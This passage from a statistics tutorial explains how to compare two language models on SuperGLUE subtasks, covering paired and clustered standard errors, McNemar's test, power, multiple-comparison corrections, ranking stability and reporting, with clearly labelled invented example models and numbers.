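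The variance that remains after pairing is useful to anyone choosing a model. If Heron is 3 points better on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 5 points across exemplar sets, Heron scores higher with about 73% of sets. Users with one of the other 27% would do better with Plover.

### A paired test with one exemplar set

With one exemplar set, each question has a single difference $d_i$, and the paired standard error that Miller recommends is

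$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

Here are invented results for the 56 CB questions.

| | Plover right | Plover wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heron right | 32 | 10 |
| Heron wrong | 4 | 10 |

Heron scores 75.0% and Plover 64.3%, a gap of 10.7 points. The paired standard error is 6.6 points, whereas treating the two scores as independent would give 8.6. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.2 to 23.6 points, so Plover could be the better model.

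McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 14 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, would occur 18% of the time. Heron would have to be right on at least 12 of the 14 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, which is a gap of 17.9 percentage points.

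This test covers new questions with the same prompt, but it leaves out exemplar variance. A tester who has run both models with the same several exemplar sets can put the differences between their marks in a table with a row for each question and a column for each set. The analysis of variance used for one model's marks then gives a standard error of the difference that includes all three variances.

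### Questions that share a passage

MultiRC violates the assumption that questions are independent, because its 4,848 candidate answers concern only 83 paragraphs. If Heron interprets a paragraph more accurately than Plover does, it will probably judge several of that paragraph's candidate answers correctly where Plover does not.

Miller's clustered version of the paired standard error allows for this:

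$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_{ic} - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

For each paragraph $c$, the tester adds up the deviations of the differences $d_{ic}$ from the overall mean difference and squares the total. Deviations that are unrelated within a paragraph largely cancel before the squaring, but if they tend to have the same sign, the total is large, and so is the standard error.

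MultiRC has about 58 candidates per paragraph, so even a weak correlation within paragraphs matters. Suppose each difference has a variance of 0.21 and any two differences from the same paragraph have a correlation of 0.05. If every paragraph has the same number of candidates, the variance of the mean is $1 + 57 \times 0.05$, or about 3.9, times what it would be if the differences were independent. The standard error rises from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

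Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. For F1, which is not an average of per-question scores, a tester can instead estimate the standard error by resampling whole paragraphs at random many times and recomputing F1 each time.

### How large a gap each subtask can detect

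Power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. At the 5% significance level, 80% power requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power.

Suppose both models have an accuracy of about 0.70 and their marks have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference between their marks is then $2 \times 0.21 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.21$, the same as the variance of one model's mark. The last two columns of the table use the invented variances given earlier ($A = 0.0025$, $Q = 0.15$, $I = 0.0575$) for each model, with a correlation of 0.5 in every part. All gaps are in percentage points.

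| Subtask | Questions | Standard error, one fixed prompt | Detectable gap, one fixed prompt | Detectable gap, any exemplars, one shared set | Detectable gap, any exemplars, ten shared sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 6.1 | 17 | 22 | 15 |
| COPA | 100 | 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 12 |
| WSC | 104 | 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 12 |
| RTE | 277 | 2.8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| WiC | 638 | 1.8 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.8 | 2 | 14 | 5 |

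The "one fixed prompt" columns support claims only about that prompt. One shared exemplar set is a poor basis for claims about exemplars in general on every subtask, and BoolQ's thousands of questions hardly help. Using ten sets reduces the smallest detectable gap on BoolQ from 14 points to 5. On CB, ten sets do slightly better than the fixed prompt because they also average out the interaction, but the smallest detectable gap is still 15 points.

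A tester who draws new exemplars for each question, and gives both models the same ones, can detect the gaps in the "one fixed prompt" column, and the result applies to exemplars in general. However, the tester can't learn from this how much results would differ between users.

Published gaps between similar small models are rarely this large. On CB, the four GPT-3 versions from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters differed by at most 9 points.

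These figures depend on how often the two models agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. At accuracy 0.70 and correlation 0.5, they agree on 79% of questions. If they agreed on 95%, as two versions of one model might, the detectable gap on CB with a fixed prompt would fall to 8 points. If both guessed at random on a balanced two-label test of the same size, the detectable gap would be 26 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests estimating the agreement rate from validation results before running the final test.

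Card and colleagues also examined published claims of improvement on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. On WNLI, a version of the Winograd task with 147 test questions, a new system had to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points for the comparison to have 80% power. The average reported improvement was 1.7 points. The 5.3-point threshold is lower than the 13 points for WSC above mainly because the best WNLI systems answered about 94% of questions correctly and so agreed on most of them. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power.

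Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose Heron is really 5 points better than Plover on CB and the standard error is 6.1. The observed gap must be at least 12 points to be significant, and this happens about 13% of the time. The significant gaps then average about 15 points, three times the true difference. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will see mostly inflated gaps.

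Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, so that it can detect a 3-point difference with probability scores. With right-or-wrong scores and a difference variance of 0.21, the same calculation gives about 1,800 questions. Among the subtasks in the table, only BoolQ has that many.

### SuperGLUE averages and many comparisons

Wang and colleagues gave every subtask equal weight in the overall SuperGLUE score because they had no fair way to choose other weights. For the six subtasks in the table, the average gap between two models has a standard error of 1.6 points with fixed prompts. Because of the equal weighting, the three smallest subtasks (CB, COPA and WSC) account for 87% of the variance in that gap, although they contain only 6% of the questions.

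With one shared exemplar set per subtask and the invented value for exemplar variance, the standard error of the average gap rises to 2.6 points, so the detectable gap is about 7 points even when averaged over six subtasks. The official score also averages CB's accuracy with its F1, which adds noise. Pooling all the questions would reduce the question-sampling error, but BoolQ would then make up 74% of the score.

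The average can also hide opposite results on different subtasks, so many papers report each model's score on every subtask. With six models there are 15 pairs to compare on each of the eight subtasks, or 120 comparisons in total. If all the models were equally good, about six of these differences would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

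He then compared six real models of about 6 to 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after. One of those three was so close to the threshold that another reasonable method found no significant difference. Each model answered more questions than any SuperGLUE subtask in the table contains, except BoolQ.

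For 120 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0004. At that threshold, the detectable gap with a fixed prompt rises from 17 to 27 points on CB and from 2.2 to 3.5 on BoolQ. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

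Mandujano Reyes recommends testing whether any of the models differ before comparing pairs. His method treats questions as random effects, and a tester can extend it to exemplars by adding a random effect for each exemplar set and another for each combination of model and set. The variance of the model-and-set effect measures how much the differences between models depend on the exemplar set. A tester can also name one main comparison in advance, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

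### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

If changing the exemplars moves every model's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, so someone who only wants the best model might not need to worry about exemplar variance.

In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues tested 11 models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Replacing the exemplars with trivial questions, or with questions from other subjects, changed the accuracies slightly but left the rankings much the same. Small changes to the prompt's wording also had little effect, but changing the answer symbols or the scoring method moved models by up to eight places in the rankings.

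The finding about exemplars is reassuring when models differ widely and the test is large. Without exemplars, the models' accuracies ranged from 41.8% to 73.4%, so small shifts could not reorder most of them. MMLU has 57 subjects, and the usual prompt takes its exemplars from the subject of the question. If each subject's exemplars shifted a model's accuracy independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over 57 equal subjects would shift with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Accuracy on a single SuperGLUE subtask with one exemplar set is not averaged in this way.

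In another experiment, closer to the SuperGLUE case, Alzahrani and colleagues gave four small models five exemplars whose correct answers were all the same letter, and tested the models on three subjects with about 100 questions each.

| Letter in all five exemplars | Phi-2, 2.7B | Yi, 6B | Mistral, 7B | Llama 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.7 | 36.7 | 34.7 | 22.0 |
| B | 41.3 | 36.3 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
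| C | 40.7 | 37.7 | 43.0 | 30.7 |
| D | 41.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 34.3 |

Llama 2 came last every time. The order of the other three depended on the letter, with Mistral third for A and first for C. With only 300 questions, some of these changes are probably noise, but RTE's validation split is about the same size, so a tester using it would face similar noise.

Romanou and colleagues found less stable rankings when they changed the text of the questions instead of the exemplars. A single small edit reordered their six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Rankings were more stable with exemplars than without, but even the mildest changes reordered the models on about half of the tasks.

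The chance of ranking two models wrongly depends on the true gap between them. With the invented variances and one shared exemplar set, the worse model scores higher about 10% of the time on CB and 2% on BoolQ when the true gap is 10 points, and 35% and 28% when it is 3 points. With ten shared sets, the figures for the 3-point gap fall to 29% and 4%. Rankings are therefore as unreliable as scores for the close comparisons that usually interest researchers, and using more exemplar sets helps much more on BoolQ than on CB.

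### What each way of reporting tells a reader

| What the paper reports | What a reader can infer | What the reader cannot infer |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy from one draw | the score of that prompt and, from the number of questions, its rough question-sampling error | how other exemplars would do |
| Mean and seed spread | how much scores on the same questions vary between users with different exemplars | the error for new questions |
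| Accuracy and standard error over questions | how the same prompt might do on new questions | how other exemplars would do |
| Best and worst draw | how much the tested prompts differed | the typical score, and how bad an untested prompt could be |
| Mean and all three variances | the standard error for any number of questions and exemplar sets | the effect of a different template or scoring rule |

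The range between the best and worst draws grows with the number of draws, as does the best draw's lead over the mean. For roughly normal accuracies, the range averages 1.7 standard deviations with three draws and 3.1 with ten, so a model tested with ten draws can look nearly twice as unstable as an equally stable model tested with three. The worst score is still useful to someone who can't check a prompt before using it, provided the paper gives the number of draws.

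A figure after a "±" sign is of little use without a definition. For the model that got 34, 39 and 31 of the 56 CB questions right, the mean is 61.9%, and all of the following are correct:

- ±7.2 is the seed spread.
- ±4.2 is the standard error of the mean over new draws on the same questions.
- ±6.2 is the standard error over new draws and new questions, given the question-by-question marks assumed earlier.
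- ±17.9 is the 95% interval over new draws on the same questions, which is wide because three draws give a poor estimate of the spread.

Published intervals often leave out the larger source of error. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard reflect only the variation between repeated runs of those tasks. Messing found that these intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he allowed for new tasks and different harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. In two other applications, where language models acted as judges, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included the choice of judge and prompt.

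Two models can differ in accuracy even when their confidence intervals overlap. Each interval includes variance from question difficulty, which largely cancels when the models are compared on the same questions. Miller therefore recommends reporting the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

Small tests also need different formulas. In the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), Bowyer and colleagues argue against intervals based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent marks are roughly normal. They found that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the questions, also perform poorly, and that other standard methods and Bayesian intervals are much more reliable. If a model gets 54 of the 56 CB questions right, for example, the normal formula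 gives a 95% interval from 91.6% to 101.3%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a better formula for proportions, runs from 87.9% to 99.0%. For BoolQ, the two intervals are almost identical.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions. They use mixed models to estimate the variance between and within questions. A paper that states which accuracy it reports removes much of the ambiguity in its error bars.

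### What the software covers

The widely used evaluation program lm-eval prints a bootstrapped standard error by default. Its developers, Biderman and colleagues, explain that this estimates how much a score might change with new questions, not how much it varies between runs or prompts. A tester who reports only this figure therefore leaves out one of the two main sources of error.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free library that reads lm-eval's output and does most of the calculations above, including McNemar's test, Holm's correction, clustered intervals and power. Chandrahas used it to check the MMLU scores of nine models in Meta's Llama 3 report. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction. He could not pair the models' answers because only the overall accuracies were public, and a paired test might have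 found more of the gaps significant.

The library's input table has columns for the question, the model, the score, the subset and repeated answers to a question, but none for the exemplar set. Entering each draw as a repeated answer and resampling whole questions would still miss the exemplar variance, because an unlucky set affects all the questions together. For the invented model on BoolQ with three sets, the library would give a standard error of about 0.7 points instead of the correct 3.0. The analysis of variance on the table of marks avoids this mistake and needs only a few lines of code.

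### A results table

The following table shows one way to report a comparison. **The models and all the numbers are invented.** Both models have 7 billion parameters and were tested with the same ten sets of eight exemplars on each subtask. The standard errors, in brackets, include the variation expected from drawing new questions and new exemplar sets.

| Subtask (questions) | Heron | Plover | Seed spread, Heron / Plover | Heron minus Plover | 95% interval | Sets with Heron ahead | Readable answers, Heron / Plover |
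|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (56) | 72.1 (5.6) | 64.1 (6.0) | 6.7 / 7.7 | +8.0 (5.5) | −2.8 to 18.8 | 8 of 10 | 98.6% / 95.5% |
| RTE (277) | 66.4 (2.8) | 61.2 (3.0) | 4.2 / 5.2 | +5.2 (2.9) | −0.4 to 10.8 | 8 of 10 | 99.3% / 97.1% |
| BoolQ (3,270) | 74.1 (1.2) | 68.0 (1.5) | 3.0 / 4.0 | +6.1 (1.5) | 3.2 to 9.0 | 9 of 10 | 99.9% / 99.0% |

Heron has the higher mean on all three subtasks, but the evidence supports a clear win only on BoolQ. The gap is largest on CB, but the evidence is weakest there. On BoolQ, most of the remaining error comes from having only ten exemplar sets, so a more careful interval for the gap would run from about 2.9 to 9.3.

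The table would need a note or an appendix with these facts:

- the shot count, and how the tester chose it
- the number of draws, and whether the models shared them
- the exemplars in each set and their order, or the seeds and code that reproduce them
- the rule for the mix of labels in a set, such as random or balanced
- the full prompt, including the instruction and the template
- the scoring rule, with the parser and token limit for generated answers or the normalisation for likelihoods
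- the share of readable answers, and how the tester marked the others
- the file and number of questions, and the number of passages if questions share them
- the exemplar variance and the question variance for each model and for the difference, along with the interaction variance
- the number of comparisons, and any correction for them

Biderman and colleagues also ask researchers to provide their evaluation code and to report how much they adjusted the prompts, on which models and with which questions. Without this, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tuned the prompt for one model and then used it for both.

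The most useful addition is a file with every mark, listed by model, question and exemplar set. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) does something similar on a small scale, showing which alternative a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose for selected COPA questions under each prompt template, with the number of correct answers for each question and each template. For the CB comparison above, the file would have 1,120 rows, and readers could use it to calculate the paired standard error, the three variances or the result of a different test.
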